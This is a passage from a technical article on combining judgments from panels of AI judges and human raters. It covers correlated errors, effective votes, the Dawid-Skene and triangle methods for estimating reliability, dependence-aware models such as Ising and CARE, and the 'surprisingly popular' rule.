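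Each judge's results form a list of 1,000 zeros and ones, with a one for each error. The correlations between these lists ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across the 36 pairs of judges, with a mean of 0.391. By the formula, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same mean correlation could never raise the total to 2.6. Five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average.

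The study repeated the measurement on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. SNLI has the same three labels. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two AI responses.

| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
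| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with its best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires the correct labels. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, so voting gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random. It would have gained 26 points if the judges' errors had been independent.

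The predictions in the last column come from a simulation. On the three language-inference datasets, the study sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and estimated each judge's confusion matrix within each group. For every item it then drew nine votes independently from these matrices, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times. The simulated judges have the same error rates as the real ones in each group, but their errors within a group are independent. Sorting by difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the predicted and the actual accuracy on MNLI.

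The study used a permutation test to check whether chance and shared difficulty could have produced the correlation. It shuffled each judge's errors separately within each difficulty group, so that each judge kept its error rate but its errors fell on random items. Over 10,000 shuffles, the mean correlation averaged 0.06 and never came near the observed 0.391.

Both checks measure difficulty by human disagreement, but items that people find easy can still be hard for AI models. When the study used ten difficulty groups instead of three, the share of the MNLI gap that difficulty explained doubled to 13.5%. This fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's argument that errors look more independent the more fully one describes the item. If each group held a single item, the grouping would explain the whole gap, since models that run separately can't influence one another. The 94% is therefore what the judges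 would achieve if each judge's errors fell on random items, and changing the voting procedure wouldn't make that happen.

Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Mixing developers didn't help much either. Two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

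Human labels on the same items were much less correlated. The study drew ten of the hundred labels for each item and treated them as a panel, which was worth 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. By the formula, these figures imply mean correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. But the comparison favors the human raters, because the majority of the same hundred labels defines the correct answer. If most people misread an item in the same way, their answer counts as correct, and their shared bias can't show up as an error. Any AI judges that read the item properly would all be marked wrong, which raises the correlation between their errors.

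### Unanimity as evidence

Independent judges who agree are very likely to be right. Suppose that each judge is right 67.5% of the time, like the average judge on MNLI, that the three labels are equally common, and that errors are split evenly between the two wrong labels. By Bayes' rule, two such judges who agree are right about 90% of the time, three are right 97% of the time, and nine are practically never wrong.

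The nine real judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items, but the actual error rate was 9.1%. The nine judges' unanimous verdict was about as reliable as agreement between two independent judges. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items on which the judges disagreed.

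Unanimity can become weaker evidence as a panel grows. Suppose that judges answer yes-or-no questions, and that 5% of the questions contain a trap that misleads every judge. On the rest, each judge is independently right 80% of the time.

| Judges, all in agreement | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 20 | 18% |

Twenty judges of this quality would all be right on only about 1% of ordinary items, but a trap makes them agree every time. When all twenty agree, a trap is therefore the more likely explanation, even though the panel's majority vote is right on almost 95% of all items. Real datasets also contain many items that are easy for everyone, which is why the nine judges' unanimous answers were still mostly right. But unanimity in a large panel should raise suspicion of a common cause when some dissent would be normal on the question.

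### Law exams and forecasts

A benchmark of Colombian law shows the same pattern with stronger models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

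Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true only compared with the best models. The average model scored 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. It lost to the top four partly because an equal vote gives Command R, which was right on 57.7% of the questions, the same weight as Gemini. The benchmark didn't include a weighted vote or a vote among the few strongest models, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from correlated errors and how much from weak models.

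They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this as a sign of the group's collective knowledge. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore no evidence of what a better voting rule could achieve.

Some of the shared failures came from the questions. Of the ten hardest, two relied on a document the models didn't have, one relied on a court ruling issued after they were trained, and one had a mistake in its answer options. These are common causes, like the misleading bank data in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example of the economists, so a sixteenth model would have faced them too.

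A plain average of language models' forecasts can be less accurate than always answering 50%. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for the probabilities of events on a prediction market. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training had ended, their average had a Brier score of 0.313. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

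Douven then used logistic regression to fit weights to 160 earlier questions with known outcomes. On the 94 new questions, the weighted combination scored 0.241. The size of a model's weight had little relation to its accuracy, but tended to be greater when the model's errors were less correlated with the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48). Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

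However, the improvement is fragile. The weighted forecast was closer to the outcome than the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so the gain came from large improvements on fewer than half of them. A formula that uses only two of the models and can't produce a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73 scored 0.243. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 0.5.

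### What the effective number leaves out

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also tested other ways of combining the votes, and concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from the panel. On MNLI, the majority vote scored 72.0% and weighting judges by their accuracy scored 72.2%. Dawid and Skene's method, which can misestimate judges' reliability when their errors are correlated, scored 70.7%. Weights based on the error correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, about a fifth of the way to the accuracy predicted for independent judges, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

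These results show that a few standard methods don't help much on this panel. Other methods still might, because the effective number describes a plain average. If the judges are unbiased overall, equally noisy and equally correlated, the plain average is the best weighted average, so the ceiling of 1/r applies to every weighted average. This may not hold if a common cause affects some judges more strongly than others.

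Suppose that judge A gives long answers one point too many and judge B gives them two points too many. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so by the formula they are worth a single vote. Yet doubling A's score and subtracting B's gives the right score for every answer. A long answer that deserves a 6 gets a 7 from A and an 8 from B, and 2 × 7 − 8 = 6.

Cancelling the bias this way increases the noise. If each judge has independent noise with variance s, the combination 2A − B has a noise variance of 4s + s = 5s, ten times that of the plain average. The method also requires knowing that B's bias is twice A's, and an aggregator that estimates this ratio badly may add more error than it removes. That may be why the correlation-based weights helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

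The harm from adding weak or redundant judges also depends on the rule for combining votes. In the nine-judge panel, removing any one of six judges made the majority vote more accurate. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves that removing a judge can't improve a rule that uses every vote optimally, because such a rule can already ignore a judge that adds nothing. The proof assumes that judges are independent given the truth, but an optimal rule can ignore unhelpful votes even without that assumption. On a benchmark with 174 reward models (models that score responses, usually for use in training), Li fitted a probability forecast to items with known answers. Its log loss, a penalty that is heaviest for confident mistakes, was 0.006 with all 174 models and 0.013 with only the five most accurate. This gain depends on having labels, which Li used for half of the items.

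### Modelling votes in pairs

One way to model dependence is to describe how pairs of judges vote together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. For yes-or-no questions, it makes the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, proportional to

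exp(a term for each judge who votes "yes" + a coupling for each pair who both vote "yes")

A positive coupling between two judges means they tend to say "yes" together, and a negative coupling means they tend not to. If the couplings are the same whichever answer is true, they cancel when the rule compares the two answers, so the best rule is still a weighted vote, though its weights differ from those for independent judges. If the couplings depend on the true answer, the best rule must also consider pairs of votes, because agreement between two judges is then evidence in itself.

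An invented example with three judges shows how much correlated errors can matter. Judge 1 votes "no", and judges 2 and 3 vote "yes". A rule that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence puts the probability of "yes" at 97%. The correct probability is 4%. Judges 2 and 3 rarely vote "yes" together, and they do so about 28 times as often when the true answer is "no" as when it is "yes".

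Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the correlation between judges' votes can carry all of the information about the truth. In their extreme case, every judge votes "yes" half the time regardless of the truth, so a single vote is uninformative. But when the true answer is "yes", most judges vote the same way, whether "yes" or "no", and when it is "no", their votes split more evenly. A rule that uses only the size of the majority therefore becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, while any rule based on individual accuracies does no better than guessing. In a second version, each judge is slightly better than chance, but the rule that assumes independence still misses a fixed share of the "yes" items, however many judges vote, because most judges vote "no" on those items.

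The model did well on real votes from six AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Same couplings for both answers | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
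| Couplings that depend on the answer | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Gains of eight to ten points over a majority vote are strong evidence that aggregation can help. But Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for best performance. If they judged performance by the true labels, the method used information that a user without labels wouldn't have. They also don't report the best single judge's performance. With answer-dependent couplings, six judges need 43 parameters and fifteen need 241, so larger panels take many more items to fit.

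### Separating quality from a hidden factor

Instead of describing every pair, an aggregator can assume that a few hidden factors explain most of the correlation. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each judge's score as a mixture:

score = (judge's sensitivity to quality × quality) + (judge's sensitivity to a hidden factor × that factor) + the judge's own error

The hidden factor might be length or formatting, and there can be several. CARE uses only the scores to work out how each pair of judges is related once the other judges' scores are held constant. It attributes part of this pattern to direct links between a few pairs, and the rest to hidden factors that affect many judges. It then picks one factor to represent quality and weights the judges accordingly. For this to work, direct links must be rare, and the factors must be unrelated to one another and affect the judges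 in sufficiently different patterns.

This version, CARE-SVD, is for numerical scores. For labels and preferences, CARE-Tensor splits the judges into three groups that are independent once quality and the hidden factor are known, and analyses how the groups' scores vary together.

With 11 to 20 small AI judges, CARE-SVD had the lowest error of the methods compared on all six scoring datasets. The largest reduction in error, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine numerical scores. Compared with the plain average on the same dataset, the reduction was 9%, and across all six it averaged 17%. A 2025 workshop version, *From Many Voices to One*, reported a maximum reduction of 25%. Results on preference datasets were mixed. On the SHP dataset, the majority vote agreed with people's preferences 62.6% of the time, CARE-SVD 54.3% and CARE-Tensor 69.5%. CARE-SVD also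 fell slightly below the majority vote on two other preference datasets.

A test with deliberate changes of style gives more direct evidence that CARE-SVD reduces shared bias but doesn't eliminate it. Adding a fake citation to a response doesn't improve its content, so its score should stay the same. On a ten-point scale, the fake citation moved the plain average by 0.33 points and CARE-SVD's score by 0.23. Added emojis and formatting moved them by 0.51 and 0.38.

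The weakest step is deciding which factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues choose the factor that explains the most shared variation between judges, reasoning that judges respond mainly to quality and that other influences are weaker or affect fewer judges. But if confident prose moves the judges' scores twice as much as quality does, the rule selects confidence instead and gives the most weight to the judges whom confident prose sways most. The result could easily be worse than a plain average.

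The mistake would be impossible to detect from the scores alone, because the judges would produce exactly the same pattern of scores if quality, rather than confidence, had the larger effect. The truth is therefore not identifiable without further information. If every judge weighs quality and confidence in the same proportions, the two merge into a single factor, and no reweighting of the judges can separate them. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to pick the right factor when the strongest one may not be quality.

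An aggregator can also use the reasoning behind the votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) merges several models' solutions into a tree that branches wherever their reasoning diverges. An auditing model then compares the steps just after each branching point and picks the branch whose reasoning is better supported, regardless of how many models took it. With small models on four benchmarks, this method was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but some model had the right answer, it recovered that answer 65% of the time, compared with 0% by definition for a majority vote. An ordinary AI judge in the same role did about as well overall as the majority vote. The auditor had been trained on problems with known answers,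 specifically to stop it from siding with the more popular branch.

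## Inferring reliability from agreement

Log-odds weights make the best use of independent votes, but calculating them requires each evaluator's accuracy, which normally can't be measured without an answer key. Dawid and Skene tried to estimate accuracy without one. Their data, according to R Documentation's *anesthesia*, came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients from standard forms. One of the five rated every form three times, several weeks apart. Nobody had the correct ratings, but an anaesthetist whose ratings rarely match anyone else's is probably making more mistakes than the others.

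Scoring the anaesthetists requires the right answers, but finding those answers requires knowing which anaesthetists to trust. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the anaesthetists' reliability until the estimates stop changing.

### The fitting loop

In the simplest version of the model, the questions are yes-or-no, each evaluator has one accuracy for all items, and evaluators err independently given the true answer. The procedure is:

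1. Guess the answers. The majority vote can serve as the first guess, as Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, point out.
2. Estimate each evaluator's accuracy as the share of items on which their vote matches the guess.
3. Use these accuracies and Bayes' rule to work out how probable each answer is on each item.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities. An evaluator who voted "yes" on an item where "yes" has a probability of 0.7 now gets credit for 0.7 of a correct answer.

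This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. No round can lower the likelihood, which is the probability of the evaluators' actual votes under the model.

Suppose that evaluators A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which the aggregator doesn't know. Over a large number of items, their votes will fall into these patterns:

| Votes | Share of items | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
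| All agree | 51% | 99% |
| C dissents | 23% | 94% |
| B dissents | 15% | 84% |
| A dissents | 11% | 51% |

The aggregator has access only to the middle column. In the first round, A matches the majority on 89% of items, B on 85% and C on 77%. These rates overstate the accuracy of B and C because each evaluator's own vote helps decide the majority. Using these rates, the aggregator estimates a 30% chance that A is right when A dissents; the correct figure is 49%. This still improves on the majority vote, which always counts A as wrong on those items. After five rounds, the estimates are 0.88, 0.81 and 0.70, and they continue to move slowly towards the true values. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as ["slow but sure"] in their abstract.

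In this example the loop corrects the aggregator's confidence but doesn't change any answers, since B and C together have slightly more weight than A. When B and C agree with each other and disagree with A, the first-round estimates imply a 70% chance that B and C are right, but the actual chance is close to 50%.

The loop can also go wrong for purely computational reasons. Shah and Zhou (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, proved that the fitting problem cannot be convex if the model allows for evaluators who guess at random. Convexity would guarantee that steadily improving the fit leads to the best one. Without it, the loop may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

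Estimation can also get stuck when it assigns an evaluator an accuracy of exactly 0 or 1. That evaluator then gets unlimited weight, so their votes determine the answers, and the next round produces the same accuracy estimate. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) report in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that EM often produces such values, including in the results of the 1979 paper. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak prior belief about each evaluator's accuracy, equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct.

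### The triangle formula

Bonald and Combes found a way to calculate the evaluators' reliabilities directly, without a loop. Reliability is twice an evaluator's accuracy minus one, so A, B and C have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Two evaluators i and j with reliabilities r(i) and r(j) agree on a yes-or-no question if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

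(1 + r(i))/2 × (1 + r(j))/2 + (1 − r(i))/2 × (1 − r(j))/2 = (1 + r(i)r(j)) / 2

Let C(ij) be the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. From the line above,

C(ij) = r(i) × r(j)

The left-hand side is observable, and the right-hand side contains what the aggregator wants to know. A third evaluator k makes it possible to separate the two factors. Multiplying C(ik) by C(jk) gives r(i) × r(j) × r(k)², and dividing by C(ij) leaves only the last term:

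r(k)² = C(ik) × C(jk) / C(ij)

In the example, A and B agree on 74% of items and disagree on 26%, so C(AB) = 0.48. Likewise, C(AC) = 0.32 and C(BC) = 0.24. The formula then gives:

| Evaluator | Calculation | Squared reliability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.32 × 0.24 / 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

In a larger panel, every pair of other evaluators gives a separate estimate of k's reliability. Bonald and Combes use the pair whose votes are most strongly correlated, because dividing by a small and noisy C(ij) would magnify sampling error. The method needs only running counts of agreements, so it can process votes as they arrive.

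Two evaluators are not enough to infer reliability from agreement. An agreement score of 0.48 could come from reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, or from 0.96 and 0.5. Adding a third evaluator who guesses doesn't help, because the guesser's agreement score with everyone is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The panel therefore needs at least three informative evaluators, meaning ones whose reliability is not zero.

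### The mirror image

The formula gives the square of each reliability, so it doesn't determine the sign. Reliabilities of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 have the same pairwise products as before (0.48, 0.32 and 0.24). In that case, the three evaluators would be right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and every true answer would be the opposite of what the aggregator had concluded.

The two explanations can't be told apart from the votes, however many items are added, because both predict every pattern of votes equally often. (If "yes" and "no" are not equally common as true answers, the second explanation must also swap their frequencies.) The fitting loop can't resolve the ambiguity either. If it starts from the minority's answers instead of the majority's, it ends at accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with exactly the same likelihood.

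Bonald and Combes resolve this by assuming that the average reliability is positive, which lets the agreement scores determine the sign of each evaluator's reliability. Adding evaluator k's squared reliability to k's agreement scores with everyone else gives a total equal to r(k) times the sum of all reliabilities. That sum is positive by assumption, so the total has the same sign as r(k). For example, if C's reliability is −0.4 instead of 0.4, C's total is 0.16 − 0.32 − 0.24 = −0.40. The negative total correctly identifies C as a contrarian, so C's votes can be reversed and used as evidence.

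The assumption is that the reliabilities have a positive sum, which can be true even when most evaluators are worse than chance. With two evaluators at −0.2 and one at 0.9, the sum is positive, and the method correctly identifies the third evaluator as the reliable one. With two at −0.6 and one at 0.9, the sum is negative, and the method gets every sign wrong, rating the two bad evaluators as better than chance and the good one as worse.

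Shah and Zhou list three assumptions that researchers commonly use to determine the signs: every evaluator is right at least half the time, the evaluators are right at least half the time on average, or one particular evaluator is right at least half the time. The last requires the least of the panel, but someone has to know which evaluator to trust. A few trusted answers can also determine the signs, as a later section explains.

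The assumption is often easy to overlook. For panels of AI judges, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the Dawid–Skene model and picks whichever of the two versions agrees with the majority vote. That study needed only the model's uncertainty about each item, which is the same in both versions. Anyone who uses the same step to choose the final answers assumes that the majority is usually right. The 60% in Pullin and colleagues' software similarly favours the version in which evaluators beat chance.

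Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) argue in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* that the analyst must state such a belief openly. They object to a flat prior, which treats both versions as equally plausible in advance, because then neither the data nor the prior distinguishes between them. One constraint they propose is that evaluators are more likely to report the correct label than any given wrong one. This is usually reasonable for doctors with a patient's file, but much less so when an item was designed to fool evaluators or a question tests a popular misconception.

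Agreement can still rule out some possible grades for the evaluators. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) compares the problem to grading an exam without an answer key, and separates consistency from soundness. A set of grades is consistent if it fits the answers the grader sees, and sound if it is true. For one evaluator on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, there are 167,668,501 possible combinations of how many answers are truly "yes" and how many of each kind the evaluator got right. Counting the evaluator's "yes" votes cuts this to about a quarter of a million. Comparing several evaluators rules out more combinations, but establishing that a set of grades is sound requires the answer key.

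### How many items the method needs

Bonald and Combes also worked out how many items their method needs to estimate all reliabilities to a given precision. They proved that this number is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the minimum for any method.

The sizes of the reliabilities are hard to estimate if few evaluators are informative. The number of items the method needs depends on the geometric mean of the second- and third-highest reliabilities, ignoring signs. If this mean halves, the method needs about 16 times as many items. One highly reliable evaluator among near-guessers is therefore hard to recognise, because its agreement with the others reveals little.

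The signs of the reliabilities are hard to determine when the average reliability is close to zero. Other things equal, halving the average quadruples the number of items needed, and this number grows without limit as the average approaches zero. Bonald and Combes prove this using two opposing groups of evaluators. For example, if two evaluators have reliabilities of 0.6, two have −0.6, and ten others have 0.02, the first two pairs contradict each other equally strongly, so only the other ten evaluators can show which pair is better. Each of the ten agrees with a member of the 0.6 pair on 50.6% of items and with a member of the −0.6 pair on 49.4%, and it takes a great many items to tell these rates apart.

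The method also depends on how many items the evaluators have in common. If each evaluator rates a random half of the items, two evaluators share only a quarter of them, so the method needs four times as many items.

### When evaluators copy each other

The derivation of the triangle formula assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that evaluators 1 and 2 copy each other, so that they always give the same answer, and that each has a reliability of 0.2. Evaluator 3 works alone and has a reliability of 0.6. The copiers' agreement score is 1, where independent evaluators would have 0.04. Each copier's score with evaluator 3 is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The formula then gives:

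- each copier: √(1 × 0.12 / 0.12) = 1.0
- evaluator 3: √(0.12 × 0.12 / 1) = 0.12

The copiers are right 60% of the time but appear to be always right. Evaluator 3 is right 80% of the time but appears to be right only 56% of the time. An aggregator that used these estimates would always follow the copiers and do worse than one that followed evaluator 3 alone.

A much weaker dependence is enough to reverse the ranking. For any agreement score C(12) between the two weak evaluators, the formula gives each of them an estimated reliability of √C(12) and gives evaluator 3 an estimated reliability of 0.12 / √C(12). The weak evaluators' estimate exceeds evaluator 3's when C(12) is above 0.12, which happens when they agree on more than 56% of items. Independent evaluators of their quality would agree on 52%.

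With three evaluators, the estimates look normal, although some other kinds of dependence produce impossible values, such as a squared reliability above 1. A fourth evaluator can expose the error. Suppose evaluator 4 also works alone, with a reliability of 0.6, so that C(34) = 0.36. The triangle of evaluator 3 and the two copiers still gives evaluator 3 a reliability of 0.12, but the triangle of evaluators 1, 3 and 4 gives the correct value, √(0.12 × 0.36 / 0.12) = 0.6. Under independence, all triangles should agree apart from sampling error, so this disagreement shows that something is wrong. Bonald and Combes's rule of using the most correlated pair would select the wrong estimate, 0.12, because for evaluator 3 that pair is the two copiers.

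No such check works if the whole panel shares a bias. Suppose that all evaluators respond to how confident an answer sounds, which is unrelated to whether it is correct, and that their votes are independent given how confident it sounds. If A, B and C recognise confidence with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their agreement scores are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, exactly as in the original example, and all triangles agree however many evaluators join. Yet each evaluator's reliability about correctness is zero. The method estimates how reliably evaluators recognise confidence and reports this as their reliability about correctness, an error CARE can also make.

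Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what can be learned from the votes of a panel of AI judges about the share of items that are truly positive, such as the share of comments that are toxic. If the judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, every share from 0% to 100% fits the votes, because the judges might vote the same way on toxic and harmless comments. Assuming that toxic comments get at least as many "toxic" votes on average as harmless ones doesn't help, because the averages could still be equal. A method that always reports an interval, and whose interval contains the true share 95% of the time, must report the interval from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

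What does help is outside evidence about the judges' error rates, even if it is rough. If w is the share of items a judge passes, and checks have shown that it passes at least a share a of acceptable answers and fails at least a share b of unacceptable ones, then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ true share of acceptable answers ≤ w / a

For the invented judge with w = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, this puts the true share between 43% and 67%. The bounds hold no matter how strongly the judge's errors depend on another judge's.

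The Dawid–Skene method has no such protection. It did slightly worse than a majority vote on one dataset in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and it fails in a simulation, covered later, where 80% of the evaluators are biased.

### Errors that depend on the label or the item

A single accuracy is a crude description of an evaluator. Li and Yu distinguish three versions of the model, which differ in how much they allow to vary:

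| Version | What varies for each evaluator | Numbers to estimate with five labels |
|---|---|---|
| General | Every error rate | 20 |
| Class-conditional | Accuracy on each true label, with errors spread evenly over the wrong labels | 5 |
| Homogeneous | One accuracy, with errors spread evenly | 1 |

The general version is the full confusion matrix described earlier. Li and Yu warn that it often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns in the sample as habits of the evaluators. Pullin and colleagues describe a compromise, a hierarchical model that estimates a separate table for each evaluator but pulls all the tables towards a common pattern, most strongly for evaluators who have rated few items. This assumes that the evaluators resemble one another.

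When evaluators' error rates depend on the label, the aggregator has to look at which labels occur together, not just at overall agreement. One approach uses the joint reports of three evaluators at a time, but with many labels most combinations are rare. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, showed that pairs are enough if, for each label, some evaluator almost never applies it to items whose true label is different. A single well-trained evaluator can meet this condition for every label, and nobody needs to know who it is, as long as everyone else has rated some of the same items. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest assigning items so that every pair of evaluators rates some in common.

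This recovers the error tables but not which label each recovered class corresponds to. There are two ways to match classes to labels for a yes-or-no question and 120 for one with five labels, and all of them fit the data equally well. Choosing between them again requires an assumption, typically that evaluators favour the correct label.

Other extensions allow items to differ. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) models three properties of each item: its difficulty, how sharply it separates good evaluators from bad ones, and how easy its answer is to guess. Including difficulty addresses one common cause of correlated errors, since a model without it attributes shared failures on hard items to the evaluators.

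Modelling item difficulty helps only if difficulty pushes accuracy towards chance but not below it. A model that also allowed misleading items, where accuracy falls below chance, could not identify them, because it would face the mirror-image problem of the earlier 0.7/0.3 panel separately on every item. For the same reason, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* that estimating error rates without true labels is especially problematic when those rates depend on features of the item.

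The Dawid–Skene model treats each point on a five-point numerical scale as a separate class and assumes that every item truly belongs to one of them. Ahn proves that if quality is continuous, this assumption keeps the method's error above a fixed minimum, however many items are rated.

### How fast the error falls

When the assumptions do hold, the error shrinks quickly as evaluators are added. Singer and colleagues restate a bound for an aggregator that knows everyone's accuracy. In terms of reliability, each evaluator multiplies the bound on the error probability by

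√(1 − reliability²)

The factor is 0.6 for an evaluator with reliability 0.8, 0.8 for one with reliability 0.6, and 0.92 for one with reliability 0.4. With ten evaluators of each kind, the bound is about 0.03%.

The share of wrong labels can still fall exponentially with the number of evaluators when their accuracies have to be estimated. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2016) showed this for a version of the fitting loop that starts from a carefully chosen point and keeps the estimated accuracies away from 0 and 1. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate, except by a constant factor in the exponent.

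In a panel with a few experts among many guessers, the speed of convergence depends on the average squared reliability, which is roughly the proportion of experts. When all evaluators are about equally good, it depends on their average accuracy, with contrarians' votes reversed. Adding items instead improves the estimates of each evaluator's accuracy. The typical error of these estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items, about as fast as if the aggregator had the answer key.

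Gao and Zhou's guarantee requires the evaluators' average accuracy to exceed one half by a small margin. Otherwise, the method may converge to the exact opposite of the truth. Its starting step also fails if "yes" and "no" are equally common. The number of items must be many times the square of the number of evaluators, which means more than two billion items for 10,000 evaluators. The loop may well work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

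The gain over majority voting is greatest when experts are rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 voters in the earlier example are experts who are always right, and the rest toss coins, a majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time. With far fewer experts, it would be little better than a coin toss. But the experts always agree with each other and the guessers don't, so with enough items the loop can find the experts. Its error then falls exponentially with the number of experts, even if they are a vanishing fraction of the panel.

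Gao and Zhou also describe a case, which they credit to Nihar Shah, where majority voting beats the Dawid–Skene model. Half of the evaluators are 80% accurate on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. The average accuracy on every item is 65%, so a majority of 100 evaluators is wrong on fewer than one item in a thousand. The Dawid–Skene model gives each evaluator a single accuracy, which depends almost entirely on the common items, so it gives almost no weight to the evaluators who are accurate on the rare ones.

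This barely affects the overall error rate if 100 of 10,000 items are rare, but the errors are concentrated on the rare items, where the panel's specialists could have prevented them. Adding evaluators of both kinds doesn't help, because the loop ignores the new specialists too. One could try to use a model that infers each evaluator's specialty along with the answers. Gao and Zhou suggest this but leave open whether it would have any guarantee.

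## Using evaluators' predictions of each other's answers

Evaluators' answers alone can't show whether a panel is mostly right or mostly wrong, because either kind of panel could give the same answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes also asking each evaluator to predict how the others will answer, which can sometimes distinguish the two cases. The aggregator then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than the evaluators predicted.

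Suppose that the true answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", and that people respond as follows:

| Answer | Share of people | Their average prediction of "yes" votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 80% |
| No | 40% | 65% |

The average prediction is that 74% of people will say "yes" (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 65%). Only 60% did, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is more popular (40% against a predicted 26%). The answer under the rule is therefore "no", even though the majority said "yes".

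Prelec and colleagues give the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many people will get it wrong.

In effect, the rule changes the share of votes that an answer needs to win. If "yes" voters predict that 80% will vote "yes" and "no" voters predict 65%, then "yes" is more popular than predicted only if it gets more than 76% of the votes. These predictions make sense if voters start out thinking both answers equally likely and know that about 93% of people would vote "yes" if it were true and 60% if it were false. The 76% threshold is halfway between those two rates.

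### Why confidence is not enough

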